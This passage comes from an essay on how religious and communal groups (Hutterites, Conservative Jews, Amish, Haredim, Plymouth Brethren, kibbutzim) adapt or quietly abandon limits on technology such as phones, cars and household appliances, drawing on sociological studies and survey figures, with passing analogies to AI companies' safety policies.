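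An unenforced rule might still matter if leaders could revive it. Battery lights would be a fair test, since a colony could take them away without harming its harvest. Fast stayed too briefly to see whether any colony did. She also left some colonies unnamed to protect the people who had talked to her, so a later visitor would struggle to find out whether the children of that preacher's wife still know that the light is forbidden.

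### Ratifying what members already do: Hutterite rules

Hutterite preachers, unlike most Old Colony ministers, have a long record of written rules, and the sociologist Joseph Eaton used it to study change. In *Controlled Acculturation* (1952), he argued that the Hutterites survived by accepting practices from the surrounding society and fitting them into their own values, at a pace the community could absorb. He thought their leaders usually gave way before pressure for a change grew strong enough to threaten the group's unity.

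Hutterites live mainly by unwritten custom, and a colony can deal with a single offender by admonishing him or making him stand up in church. Eaton found that preachers tended to ask for a written rule only when a new practice had become common in one or more colonies. A written ban was therefore a sign that many people were already doing what it banned. If the ban failed, the preachers might later adopt a milder rule that allowed some of the practice and banned the rest.

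Hutterite rules show when leaders decided they had to respond to a practice, but they don't reliably show when members began it or whether they stopped. A historian who dated change by the rules alone would place it too late. He might also mistake a period of widespread disobedience for a strict one because leaders issued many new prohibitions.

The word "controlled" therefore overstates the preachers' role. They had some control over how fast a practice spread and on what terms they would accept it, but members often chose what would change. Eaton's claim that leaders gave way early enough to prevent a breakup is also hard to test, because the main evidence is that the Hutterites had not broken up. A proper test would need colonies where leaders held out longer, and a measure of discontent taken before anyone knew the outcome.

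Change can come from leaders as well as members. In *Health Promotion and Hutterite Cultural Change*, Jeffries (1996) examined attempts to reduce heart disease in six Alberta colonies. She found that habits changed in several ways: leaders sometimes took the initiative, individuals made their own decisions, and colonies put existing practices into new categories. She stresses that the Hutterites regard their principles as fixed but apply them flexibly. They can therefore buy the latest farm machinery without seeing a contradiction, because they consider it a tool for the good of the community.

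In 1528 the Hutterites adopted common ownership, which they call the community of goods. Peter and Whitaker, in *The Acquisition of Personal Property Among Hutterites and Its Social Dimensions*, describe how private possessions nevertheless accumulated in the years before 1981, mainly in the Dariusleut branch. Their account shows that such possessions can accumulate before a preacher proposes a rule.

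It often began with the regular allowances of cloth, honey, fruit and wine that the colony gave families and expected them to consume at home. But nobody could regulate what they did there, and some people had more than they wanted. A woman might give spare cloth to a married daughter in another colony. The rules did not formally allow this, but few Dariusleut colonies would still have objected. The daughter could then wear a different blouse from her neighbours, although colonies bought cloth in bulk partly so that everyone would dress alike. A mother who already had enough bedding for a new baby could sell the bedding the colony issued for it and keep the money.

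Cash also came in. One colony had raised its personal allowance to $10 a month for each adult, while others gave as little as $2 to $4. Members who travelled on colony business could save part of their daily expense money, and some spent the savings on sweets for favoured children at home. Men did odd jobs for neighbouring farmers and kept some or all of the pay. Relatives with their own money could buy wedding presents, which might fill whole rooms. The presents included toasters and cooking equipment, even though members ate together in the colony's dining hall.

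Peter and Whitaker call these practices "grey areas", in which small departures brought gossip but no formal punishment. Hutterites customarily expected an offender to confess and ask for forgiveness, so a colony could tolerate a minor offence for a long time while it waited. Homes had also become more private, and relatives could be trusted to overlook things. When enough people had adopted a practice, it became the new standard. But if somebody broke a rule too flagrantly, the scandal led the colony to reassert the old practice, which halted the change for a time or even reversed it.

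Peter and Whitaker argue that the Hutterites have repeatedly redefined the community of goods since their earliest years, and that this has helped them avoid ruptures. Eaton makes a similar argument, but here the rule's purpose is unusually easy to check. Peter Rideman, an early leader, wrote around 1540 that members should share material things so that one would not have plenty while another went without. Early colonies allowed differences based on need, giving more food to people who did heavy work.

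The new differences depended on other things, such as how many relatives a couple had in other colonies and how much those relatives could spend. Peter and Whitaker saw inequality in how houses were furnished. By Rideman's standard this was erosion, although a toaster matters little compared with the land and the houses, which still belonged to everyone.

### Granting an exception for the rule's own sake: driving to synagogue

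In 1950, American rabbis relaxed a Sabbath rule in the hope of saving the Sabbath, whereas the Hutterites never decided that private gifts would strengthen the community of goods. The ruling came from the law committee of the rabbinical association of Conservative Judaism, a movement that treats Jewish law as binding but open to development.

Traditional law forbids Jews to light a fire on the Sabbath, and a petrol engine burns fuel. The law also limits how far a person may travel beyond his town that day. These rules caused little difficulty for most Jews in the older city neighbourhoods, who lived within a short walk of a synagogue. After the war, many families moved to suburbs where the synagogue might be miles away. Many already drove on Saturdays to work, the shops and services.

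Three rabbis, Morris Adler, Jacob Agus and Theodore Friedman, wrote the majority's opinion, *A Responsum on the Sabbath*. They presented it as part of a campaign to revive Sabbath observance, in which members would also commit to observing the day at home. They granted that avoiding car travel helped keep the Sabbath restful and families together. But if a family lived too far from the synagogue to walk, they allowed it to drive there and back. They called attendance under those conditions "an expression of loyalty to our faith".

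Their legal argument depended on why the driver burns the fuel. He wants to move the car and has no use for the fire, so they held that driving broke only a lesser prohibition, which the rabbis of antiquity had added to biblical law. Such a prohibition could give way to an important religious duty. Public worship had become such a duty, they argued, because a family that stopped attending synagogue might soon lose all connection with Jewish life.

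The committee was divided. Ben Zion Bokser argued for allowing electric lights on the Sabbath but not driving. Opponents of the driving permission doubted that anyone could limit it to trips to the synagogue. A neighbour who sees a car pull out on Saturday morning cannot tell whether it is going to the synagogue or to a department store, and the driver can easily stop at the store on the way home.

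Later judgments from inside the movement have been harsh. Marshall Sklare, the leading sociologist of the movement, concluded in the 1972 edition of his book *Conservative Judaism* that the hope of reviving observance by adapting the law had proved illusory. In 1990 the movement's law committee in Israel, where more people live near a synagogue, declined to follow the American ruling and decided against riding to services. In 2003 Ismar Schorsch, then chancellor of the seminary that trains many of the movement's rabbis, called the American decision a mistake. He thought that by making it, the movement had given up on persuading people to live close to the synagogue and form a community there on the Sabbath.

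Schorsch's criticism is similar to the Amish argument that cars would pull a community apart. Once driving is acceptable, a family can move five miles away and still attend services. Its old neighbours then have one fewer household to visit on foot and a little less reason to stay.

It is much harder to show that the ruling caused the decline. The suburbs were growing anyway, and most of the people it addressed had stopped keeping the Sabbath strictly before 1950. Many Orthodox synagogues of the same period kept the prohibition on driving but did not enforce it, and some of their members drove to services and parked round the corner. The prohibition was still in place when a more observant generation wanted to live by it, and Orthodox families in many cities now pay a good deal for houses within walking distance of a synagogue. This suggests that an unenforced rule can be easier to restore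 than one that leaders have formally relaxed. But the comparison is loose, because families who wanted a stricter life could choose Orthodoxy, and less observant ones could leave it.

Any judgment of the ruling also has to consider what would have happened without it. Some families who drove to services would otherwise have stayed at home, and their children might have had no Jewish education, but nobody counted these families. The 1950 opinion was meant both to revive the Sabbath and to keep people in the synagogue, and it could have done the second without the first.

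### When reinterpretation is adaptation

A rule's wording is the least informative gauge of its force in these cases. The ban on home telephones and the instruction to harvest with horses have both gone unchanged in wording for decades. But an Old Order member in Lancaster who put a telephone in the kitchen would probably hear from the deacon, while a farmer on Fast's colony could drive his tractor past the preacher's house. A quick way to check whether a rule still has force is to look for somebody who wants to do something and cannot because of the rule as the community now reads it. The feed-mill owner with a telephone in his outdoor toilet was such a person in 1940. If there is no such person, the rule no longer limits what people do, though it may still express what they believe.

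A community's practice alone doesn't show whether it is adapting a limit or slowly abandoning it, since a church that gives up half of a limit will still refuse the other half. Telling the two apart requires a purpose recorded before the change. Rideman recorded one for the Hutterites four centuries before the toasters arrived. The rabbis of 1950 wrote down what they hoped for from the Sabbath, so later critics could judge them by it. The Lancaster Amish left less in writing, but the story of the overheard gossip is specific enough to show what had alarmed them.

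It also helps to ask who gave something up. Hutterite colonies that came to accept private gifts asked nothing of the people who had been giving them, and suburban families who already drove to services could keep driving. Nolt found that some Amish districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had recently accepted black-box wireless telephones, and that members who owned mobile phones gave them up in return. The districts conceded that the new telephones might be brought into houses more easily, which meant giving up part of the old rule about the home, but mobile phones worried them more. Members' willingness to give up a device they already used is evidence that the rule's purpose still counts. That evidence is missing when a community, or a company rewording its commitments on AI, only permits what it or its members have already begun to do.

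## Hidden use: when a breach leaves no visible trace

The Amish members who gave up mobile phones in exchange for black-box telephones may all have kept their word, but their neighbours had no easy way to check. Anyone passing by can see a parked car, a power line running to a house or a tractor in a field, so the church needs no inspectors to find them. But a mobile phone is visible only while somebody is using it, and only to people nearby.

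The people who know about a hidden phone are usually relatives, friends or workmates, who have good reasons not to report it, and some of them own phones themselves. If a deacon does hear of a phone, its owner can promise to get rid of it and then put it in a drawer. David Weaver-Zercher, reviewing Ems's book for Anabaptist World, asks how a bishop could know whether a member has really put a smartphone away or is just hiding it. The wired telephone was easier to police, since a directory listing got the Lancaster quarry owner into trouble in 1940 and a mobile phone needs no listing. Similarly, unannounced changes to an AI developer's published policy can go unnoticed unless somebody compares the versions.

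Visibility may also influence which limits a church defends. Ems (2014), in *Amish Workarounds*, recounts an earlier study of a northern Indiana settlement that argued over kerosene refrigerators in the 1980s. One conservative bishop lost his position and a small group left for Michigan, but many of the churches accepted the refrigerators. The same churches kept buggies, plain clothes and horses in the fields, which anyone can see, whereas only visitors to the house see the refrigerator. The churches approved the refrigerators openly, so this was not a case of hidden use. But if members care most about visible limits, a ban on something pocket-sized has less support to begin with.

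### How a secret majority can form

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how a rule can lose most of its support without anybody noticing. People often misstate what they want because they fear what others will think. Kuran called this preference falsification. When people decide what to say in public, they weigh the result they want, the effect on their reputation and the discomfort of pretending. One voice rarely changes the result, so they mostly weigh reputation against discomfort. Kuran was writing about opinions, such as professed support for the communist governments of eastern Europe, but his account also fits the hidden use of forbidden devices.

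A member of a congregation that bans phones gets one for some practical reason and keeps it out of sight. A friend who notices says nothing, perhaps because he has one too. Members judge how many others comply by what they can see, so each user thinks he is one of a few. Nobody proposes changing a rule that seems to have nearly everyone's support. This can go on for years, until something reveals how many members have phones.

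Suppose that 60 of a church's 100 members own phones, but each owner has seen only five phones besides his own. Each would carry his openly if he thought at least half the members had one, but he knows of only six, so he keeps his hidden. Then a barn catches fire one night, and all 60 pull out their phones to call for help. Nobody has bought a phone or changed his mind, but the owners now know they are the majority, so they stop hiding their phones and the ban ends.

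If only 40 members had owned phones, they would have learned from the same fire that they were outnumbered, and the ministers would have learned whom to visit. Exposure can therefore preserve a limit as well as end it. Leaders who suspect widespread cheating cannot know in advance which will happen, so they have a reason not to count how many members are breaking the rule.

Kuran's account helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised even people who had long opposed those governments, but it is much less useful for prediction. Before a collapse, a rule everyone sincerely supports looks the same as one most people secretly break, and afterwards anybody can say the support was false. Testing the account requires a private count of how many people break the rule, taken while the rule still stands.

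### What anyone knows about Amish phones

No such count exists for the Amish. Ems kept meeting owners of forbidden cell phones, and Weaver-Zercher described an unspoken deal under which ministers mostly leave discreet users alone. Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech* describes the etiquette as not rubbing it in people's faces. Ems regards this discretion as a sign of respect for shared values. Weaver-Zercher was unconvinced, and compared it to hearing that his son respects his values because he breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. He also mentioned an Amish man who regularly texts a friend of Weaver-Zercher's but wishes he did it less, because he thinks texting will end Amish life.

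The closest thing to a figure for hidden use comes from Lancaster County. Peaceful Societies (2007) summarises interviews by the Lancaster New Era with Amish men who all asked to remain anonymous. The bishops strongly disapproved of cell phones but did not know who had them. A harness maker had given up his wired telephone and used his cell phone at home all the time. One man guessed that at least half of the county's Amish had a personal phone, but he included wired lines in heated sheds, so his guess is weak evidence of how many had cell phones.

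Ten years later, in the Bend Bulletin's *Amish still use the buggy, but smartphones are catching on* (2017), an Amish woodworker named John said that his people were not supposed to have cell phones or computers, but that business required them and "that phone moves into the house". The article also describes a young woman in Amish dress scrolling on a smartphone beside a farmers' market. An 18-year-old said her youth leaders asked the group not to use phones at church gatherings, so the leaders already assume that the young people own them.

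These reports support the first two of Kuran's steps, private use and mutual silence, better than the third. The Lancaster men described phone use as common and did not think they were exceptions. The bishops knew that many members had cell phones, even if they could not name the owners. This looks more like an open secret than a hidden majority, and a sudden shift is less likely when most people already suspect the truth.

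The academic samples are small. Nolt notes that Ems's book rests on interviews with 35 Amish businesspeople, who need phones more than most. *Negotiating agency* (Neriya-Ben Shahar, 2017) uses questionnaires about the internet from 82 women, about half Amish and half Haredi. Neither sample was meant to show how many members break a rule.

Survey researchers can estimate hidden use without exposing anyone through a method called randomised response. Each member tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether he owns a cell phone. A yes therefore doesn't reveal whether that member owns one. If 130 of 200 members answer yes, about 100 of them did so because the coin landed heads. The other 30 come from the roughly 100 members who got tails, which suggests that about 30 per cent of the church owns a phone. A settlement would have to agree to take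 part, and its leaders might prefer not to know how many members own phones.

### A phone number as a badge

Haredi rabbis in Israel made phones easier to check by giving the permitted ones a recognisable number. They had first banned the internet outright, but then a Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with mobile companies to develop a "kosher" phone. According to *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 article from the Israeli security research institute INSS, the phone has no internet access, text messages, camera, video or radio. The committee also blocks calls to numbers it considers unacceptable. Early in 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that blocks on tens of thousands of numbers had affected about half a million Haredim and a psychiatric hotline. One phone company replied that the committee alone decides what to block.

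Kosher numbers begin with distinctive digits, so anyone who receives a call can tell whether the caller is using a kosher phone. According to Iyun's *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?* (2022), an essay by a Haredi writer, parents also need a kosher number to enrol their children in school. Israel National News reported stricter rulings, particularly in the Gur Hasidic movement, that barred internet users from serving as witnesses, leading prayers or even raising their own children.

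The phones also affected whom people talked to. From 2008 to 2015 the essay's author had a plan with 500 free minutes for calls to other kosher phones. Calls to anyone else cost half a shekel a minute, so he spoke to those people only when he had to.

A kosher number proves that someone owns a kosher phone, but he may also own another. The essay describes families with one phone for the school and one for everybody else, and a joke that every Haredi knows about reaching into the wrong pocket. It reports that in some respectable communities, owning two phones is practically the norm. Its one statistic is official data that 87 per cent of residents of Beit Shemesh, a city with many Haredim, own two or more mobile devices. This is weak evidence because not everyone in the city is Haredi, and if the statisticians counted by household, a couple with one phone each would count as owning two.

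Kosher phone numbers became the subject of a national dispute when Yoaz Hendel, then communications minister, tried to make them portable. Since 2007 Israelis had been able to keep their number when they changed phone companies, but a kosher number could move only to another kosher line. Hendel wanted Haredim who bought smartphones to have the same right as other citizens. Leaders called the plan a worse threat than the Holocaust, and in November 2021 dozens of senior rabbis went to his office to object.

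In *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025) describe kosher phone numbers as part of a system for identifying members with unauthorised phones. They analysed 1,905 posts from a Haredi online forum and found that people there saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. According to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*, Hendel ordered that users over 18 be allowed to move their numbers to smartphones after Passover. The High Court then postponed the change by several months. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* judged that the delay had effectively ended the plan, because the government would soon leave office.

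The Iyun essay argues that the reform would have changed little about who went online and mainly saved people the expense of a second phone. It also argues that the rabbis were defending a mark of membership, like a black hat, that had lost most of its content. That is plausible, but the number may still have deterred some people, since a family that could not afford two phones, or did not want to live with the deception, had to choose one.

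In August 2026, during a televised hearing about regional radio stations, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Yitzhak Amit, mentioned the open secret that a considerable share of Haredim reportedly carry a kosher phone for show and a real one in the other pocket. Commenting on Stern's (2026) report, *Justice Yitzhak Amit at the High Court*, one reader objected that a court should rely on data, not rumour. Another put the share at 80 per cent, and a third said it was certainly not everyone. The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* reported that the Haredi party Shas called the remarks brazen and mocking. Tzimuki (2026), in *Complaint against the Supreme Court president*, reported that after a formal complaint, Amit expressed regret for the hurt he had caused.

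The sudden shift Kuran describes depends on people learning something new, but Amit told Haredim only what they had joked about for years. The sanction also depends on what a parent can show a school, not on what the school privately believes. A parent with two phones can satisfy the school and still go online, so he has less reason to demand a new rule than a parent who must choose between the two. Hidden use can therefore keep a rule in place long after the rule has stopped preventing much.

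### What the Haredi figures measure

The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025), published by the Israel Democracy Institute, gives survey figures covering fifteen years for the share of people aged 20 and over who use the internet.

| Years | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% | 70% |
| 2010–11 | 38% | 76% |
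| 2012–13 | 43% | 78% |
| 2014–15 | 42% | 83% |
| 2016–17 | 43% | 88% |
| 2018–19 | 54% | 90% |
| 2021–22 | 68% | 94% |
| 2023–24 | 69% | 94% |

The institute's figures are official statistics, evidently from the Central Bureau of Statistics' Social Survey, which interviews a sample of adults. They therefore depend on what people are willing to tell a government interviewer, and someone who hides a smartphone from his neighbours may also hide it from the interviewer. If 40 per cent of Haredim had used the internet in 2008–09 and three in ten of those users had denied it, the result would still have been 28 per cent. Part of the later rise could then come from people becoming more willing to admit using it. The Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) reports a telephone survey of 795 Haredim in which around 80 per cent said they used the internet, well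 above the official figure for 2022.

Using the internet is not necessarily a breach, either. In 2014 two leading rabbis, Kanievsky and Karelitz, permitted filtered mobile internet for earning a living. INSS reports that the share of Haredim with mobile internet then doubled from 15 to 30 per cent by 2020. It also reports that a Haredi research company found filters on about 78 per cent of home connections. INSS concludes that most users stay within limits their leaders have approved.

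That conclusion is too reassuring. INSS puts the share of Haredim on social networks, which the rabbis do not permit, at 15 per cent in 2020. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* reports that 64 per cent of Haredim were online that year and that half of those were on social networks, or 32 per cent of all Haredim, about twice the INSS figure. The institute may have counted WhatsApp as a social network, which would explain some of the gap.

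The timing is another reason to give the rabbis' permission less credit than INSS does. Overall use stayed flat for several years around 2014 and rose only later, from 43 per cent in 2016–17 to 54 per cent in 2018–19 and 68 per cent in 2021–22, after the pandemic had begun. Many people probably went online because they needed to, whether or not a rabbi had approved.

### Supervised versions of the device

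Leaders who cannot keep a device out can offer a version they control. Amish ministers hoped the black-box phone, which members had designed, would serve this purpose. Haredi leaders approved smartphones limited to email, WhatsApp and selected websites. The Israeli parliament has also made it easier to manage with a basic kosher phone. According to Arutz Sheva's *Good News for Owners of Kosher Phones* (2026), in July 2026 it required public bodies to send voice messages to people who cannot receive digital ones, so that they would not miss deadlines. That should remove one excuse for a second phone, though a reader of the Iyun essay complained that banks and insurers also insist on sending codes by text.

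Technical controls can fail without anyone intending it. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* reported that in September 2026, students at a large Jerusalem yeshiva were trying to download religious lectures when they discovered that their specially approved phones could run almost any app. The yeshiva had issued the phones to compete with unrestricted smartphones disguised as kosher ones. It had taken a deposit of 1,500 shekels from each student to deter deliberate tampering, but the deposit could not prevent the filter itself from failing.

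The Plymouth Brethren Christian Church has built a more thorough system. Its members live among other people but try to stay morally and socially separate. Knowles, in *The Appropriation of Information and Communication Technologies by the Plymouth Brethren*, traces how the church came to accept computers. In 1925 its leader called radio antichristian, and in 1982 a later leader, James Symington, condemned computers in similar terms, when some members were already using them for business. In 2003 the current leader, Bruce Hales, suggested that Brethren firms use other companies' computers to avoid owning any, much as the Amish minister Noah's firm did. Two years later the leaders allowed car phones because public telephones were disappearing.

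In 2006 Hales and other leaders set up a company to choose and adapt equipment for members. In 2008 it supplied the first approved computers, along with mobile phones that had no text messages, camera or internet. Its successor, Universal Business Team, later designed a filter that can take random screenshots of members' computers and store them in a central database, where reviewers look for breaches. Like an Amish farmer with a car in his yard, a member using his computer never knows who will see.

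Knowles argues that the change protected the church's separation from the world. Brethren firms were struggling to compete without computers, and if they had closed, members would have had to work for outsiders, so the church adapted its limit. But he relied largely on leaders' published teaching and on conversations with members, and he gives no figures for how many breaches the screenshots caught or how many members owned other devices, so nobody outside the church can say whether the supervision worked.

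The permission seems to have widened. Knowles describes the internet as being for business and education only. The church says on its website, in *Do the Plymouth Brethren use technology?*, that members use computers and smartphones at home as well as at school and work, and that some watch the news or documentaries on a computer. They generally still avoid television, on the grounds that nobody can filter it. The filter may be keeping out what the leaders fear most, even as members use computers for more of what a television would have offered. It can also record only what happens on computers that have it installed, so a member who wants privacy needs a second device, as many Haredim have found.

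## Generational turnover: members who inherit a limit they did not choose

Any limit that outlasts its founders comes to depend on people who never chose it. Most of the Haredim who carry a second phone, for example, were born into the community whose rule they are evading.

Founders select themselves. Nobody joins a persecuted church, or a commune in a malarial valley, without caring a good deal about it, and the people who adopt a rule also remember the argument that led to it. Their children get the rule without the conviction or the memory. An Amish man who lived through the quarrel of 1910 could explain that telephones had spread gossip. His granddaughter may know only that telephones do not belong in the kitchen, which helps her less when somebody offers her a smartphone. (An AI company faces a similar loss when the staff who wrote its safety policy leave.)

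Members who lack the founders' commitment will break a rule when it becomes too burdensome, while those who never learned its purpose may obey it faithfully and still let in a new device that does the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Members who don't know the purpose may also decide, as the dissenters at Shipyard did about rubber tyres, that the rule was only ever a human invention.

### Niebuhr's argument and its critics

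The American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929). He distinguished a church, into which people are born, from a sect, which adults join by choice and which sets itself against the society around it. He concluded that the sectarian form of organisation is "valid only for one generation". Once members have children, they must teach and discipline them, so a fellowship of converts becomes more like a school. The children rarely hold their beliefs as fervently as parents who formed theirs in conflict, sometimes at the risk of their lives. Niebuhr also argued that people who work hard and spend little tend to grow richer, and that wealth gives them more dealings with the outside world.

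The Quakers changed in the direction this argument implies, but more slowly. English Quakers began to count members' children as members by birth in 1737 but did not stop requiring plain dress and speech until 1860.

The British sociologist Bryan Wilson objected in *An Analysis of Sect Development* (1959) that Niebuhr had generalised from one kind of sect. Groups that try to convert people widely do tend to relax, but groups that withdraw from the world often don't, and a sect can require members' children to pass the same test as outsiders. Niebuhr's choice of cases also favoured his conclusion. He wanted to explain where America's large denominations came from, so he looked mainly at sects that had become respectable and had little reason to study those that stayed small and strict. His claim is hard to refute if any change counts in its favour, since every sect changes somewhat in thirty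 years.

An invented example shows how much a test for children could matter. Suppose 80 per cent of committed members' children grow up committed to the limit, and 30 per cent of lukewarm members' children do. If c is the committed share of one generation of members, the committed share of their children is p = 0.3 + 0.5c. Suppose also that all the committed children stay, but a share x of the lukewarm ones leave before joining. The committed share of the next generation of members is then p / (p + (1 − x)(1 − p)).

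| | No lukewarm children leave | A quarter of them leave | Three quarters of them leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders committed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Children committed | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Grandchildren committed | 70% | 78% | 93% |
| Committed share in the long run | 60% | 72% | 93% |
| Children lost per generation in the long run | 0% | 8% | 18% |

A community that keeps everyone loses much of its commitment within two generations, while one that lets most of its doubters go stays almost as committed as its founders were. The second community must be able to sustain the loss of nearly a fifth of its children each generation, which it can easily do if its families have seven children.

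### The Amish answer

Adult baptism requires young Amish people to decide whether to accept the limits they grew up with. From about the age of 16, they spend weekends with their peers in a period called *Rumspringa*, or running around. Some youth groups meet to sing hymns under parental supervision, while in others members own cars and hold parties. Parents may object, but the Ordnung does not yet bind their children. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) reports that people who never join lose some contact with their families, but those who leave after baptism are shunned, which often cuts them off completely. Leaving therefore does the least harm to family ties at the age when most doubters are making up their minds.

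Schooling comes before baptism and leaves Amish children less choice. Most attended rural public schools until officials began merging these into larger ones, and Amish parents responded by building their own. These schools generally stop after the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not compel Amish parents to send their children to high school. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had hardly considered what the children wanted. He pointed out that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish tradition. A young person with eight years of schooling can still refuse baptism, but has fewer ways to earn a living afterwards than a non-Amish neighbour with a high school diploma.

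The system is probably weakest at teaching the reasons for its rules. Baptism classes usually work through the Dordrecht Confession, a Mennonite statement of faith from 1632, which contains nothing about cars. The bishop also explains the Ordnung, and Amish magazines discuss the reasons behind particular rules. In 2001 one of them, *Family Life*, ran an article on how the shrinking number of farmers was affecting the younger generation.

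### Leaving the farm in Geauga and Lancaster

On a farm, parents and children work side by side, away from outsiders, and both the Amish and the scholars who study them have long believed that this keeps the young in the church. The anthropologists Greksa and Korbin tested this belief in the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio. The share of household heads there who farmed fell from 31 per cent in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1993, as men took jobs in factories, lumber yards and construction.

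The data came from the settlement's own 1993 directory, in which parents reported what had become of their children. The directory covered 1,631 families. Of these, 674 had at least one child aged 18 or over, for a total of 3,768 adult children. About 8 per cent of these adult children were no longer Amish, and the share was far higher among the oldest.

| Year of birth | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
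|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Departures fell from almost a third to one in twenty while the settlement was moving off the land. The figures have weaknesses, but these could not plausibly account for so large a fall. The oldest group contains only 181 people, and the directory does not separate people who left before baptism from those who left after. Among the people Greksa and Korbin counted as non-Amish, 29 per cent had no status given by their parents, and some of these may have been Amish in another settlement.

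The comparison by the father's job is less convincing. At least one child had left in 15 per cent of farming families and 23 per cent of the others. Most of that difference came from a group of miscellaneous occupations, including a butcher and a golf course employee, where the figure was 42 per cent. It was 13 per cent for men in factories and lumber and 12 per cent for men in construction, both slightly below the figure for farmers. But the groups evidently differed in age. Fewer than 30 per cent of household heads in factories, lumber and construction had an adult child, compared with half of the farmers and three quarters of the miscellaneous group. Most of the wage workers were presumably younger men, whose few grown children came of age when hardly anybody was leaving. A fair test would compare children born in the same years.

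Greksa and Korbin report that a study of Lancaster County by Julia Ericksen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with non-farmers' children 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children. Ericksen and colleagues suggested that farmers had saved more money to buy land for the next generation. Their study covered an earlier period, which may explain some of the difference. Farming also had more prestige in Lancaster, where many men worked for wages only until they could buy a farm. A son there who took a factory job might feel that he had missed a normal Amish life. In Geauga, factory work was part of a normal Amish life, since no occupation ranked above the others as long as it supported a family.

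Families seem to matter at least as much as occupations. If the eldest child in a Geauga family left, at least one younger child left in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent if the eldest stayed. Just 22 families accounted for 37 per cent of all departures. Something in those homes may have driven the children away, or they may have followed a brother who was doing well outside. Year of birth could also explain part of the pattern, since the children of older families all grew up when leaving was common.

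Greksa and Korbin took the low departure rate as a sign that core Amish values had not weakened. But a church can also keep more of its children by asking less of them. The Amish in Geauga had come to accept factory work, which would once have been grounds for excommunication. In the invented example, fewer children leave and commitment is weaker, because more of the lukewarm children stay. A directory of who is still Amish is therefore not enough to tell whether their limits on technology prevent as much as their grandparents' did.

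### The kibbutz: who brought in the kettle

When children on a kibbutz grew up, they also had to decide whether to apply for membership, and the existing members voted on them (Carmon and Palgi, 2012, *Kibbutz*). Young Jewish immigrants had created these secular communities, the first in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members received equal shares whatever work they did, and for a long time they owned nothing privately, not even their clothes.

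The objections to household appliances followed from these principles. Some members who had served in the British Army during the Second World War came home with small radios. Others protested that private property would be the end of the kibbutz, according to Darom's *Kibbutz Shorts* (2006). In the 1950s members argued bitterly over whether couples could have tea-kettles, because people who made tea in their rooms would spend less time in the communal dining hall.

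This was a reasonable fear. *From utopia to suburbia* (Zandberg, 2011) describes a history of kibbutz planning by the architect Freddy Kahana, which traces how the electric kettle turned a sink and a counter into a kitchenette. A small refrigerator and a stove followed, and eventually the kitchenette became a full kitchen. Members could then cook what they liked when they liked, and the dining hall lost much of its purpose. In Time's *Behavior Change on the Kibbutz*, one member said that attendance at the members' assembly on Saturday nights was well down because the television detective series *Ironside* started at the same hour.

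The opponents of the kettle had stated their purpose beforehand, and what they feared happened, so this was erosion by any of the three gauges. But the timing does not fit generational turnover. In the 1950s most kibbutzim were ten to twenty-five years old, and the adults who wanted kettles were largely founders or people who had joined by choice. Some of them had never meant to live so austerely for ever. When Huqoq was built after the war, its 80 pioneers slept six to a room. "We were young and we knew it wouldn't stay this way," one of them, Netzer, told the Los Angeles Times (1987). By then, couples at Huqoq had two-room apartments with colour television.

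The end of the children's houses is a better example of a change that heirs may have brought about. Kibbutz children originally slept and ate together under trained carers and saw their parents for about two hours a day, partly so that they would learn to put the group first. Most kibbutzim gave this up in the 1970s and 1980s, under pressure from parents who wanted their children at home. Many of those parents must have grown up in children's houses themselves, as the founders had not.

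### Why the heirs' choice did not protect equal sharing

Only about a third of the children stayed on the kibbutz for life. A survey published in 1990 by the sociologist Menachem Rosner and colleagues nevertheless found each generation less ideological than the one before. By the reasoning of the invented example, such heavy losses should have left very committed members.

One explanation is that members of an equal-sharing commune may leave because they could earn more elsewhere, whereas the example assumes that only the lukewarm go. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. In related work, he linked the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 and followed 1,577 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, of whom 343 had left by 1995. People with degrees and those in academic or managerial jobs left at the highest rates, and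 the difference was greater than among people moving to the city from other rural places. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* notes that these data cover only twelve years, so they may not describe earlier generations.

Amish leavers are less likely to be the community's best earners, since nearly everyone has the same eight years of school and a good carpenter can keep what he earns. On a kibbutz, staying could be the default for somebody born there. The vote to admit him depended on whether his neighbours liked him and thought he worked hard, and he did not have to renounce anything in particular.

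### Separating the heirs from the debts

Kibbutzim also went through a financial crisis during the years covered by the census comparison. They had borrowed heavily from the 1970s, largely for housing, on loans that inflation kept cheap. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation, interest rates rose sharply, and many kibbutzim could not repay. By 1989 the movement owed nearly $6 billion, or about $50,000 per person, according to The Forward's *What Actually Undermined the Kibbutz*. The article blames the repayments rather than any failure to produce. Members with marketable skills began to leave, and kibbutzim looked for ways to keep them.

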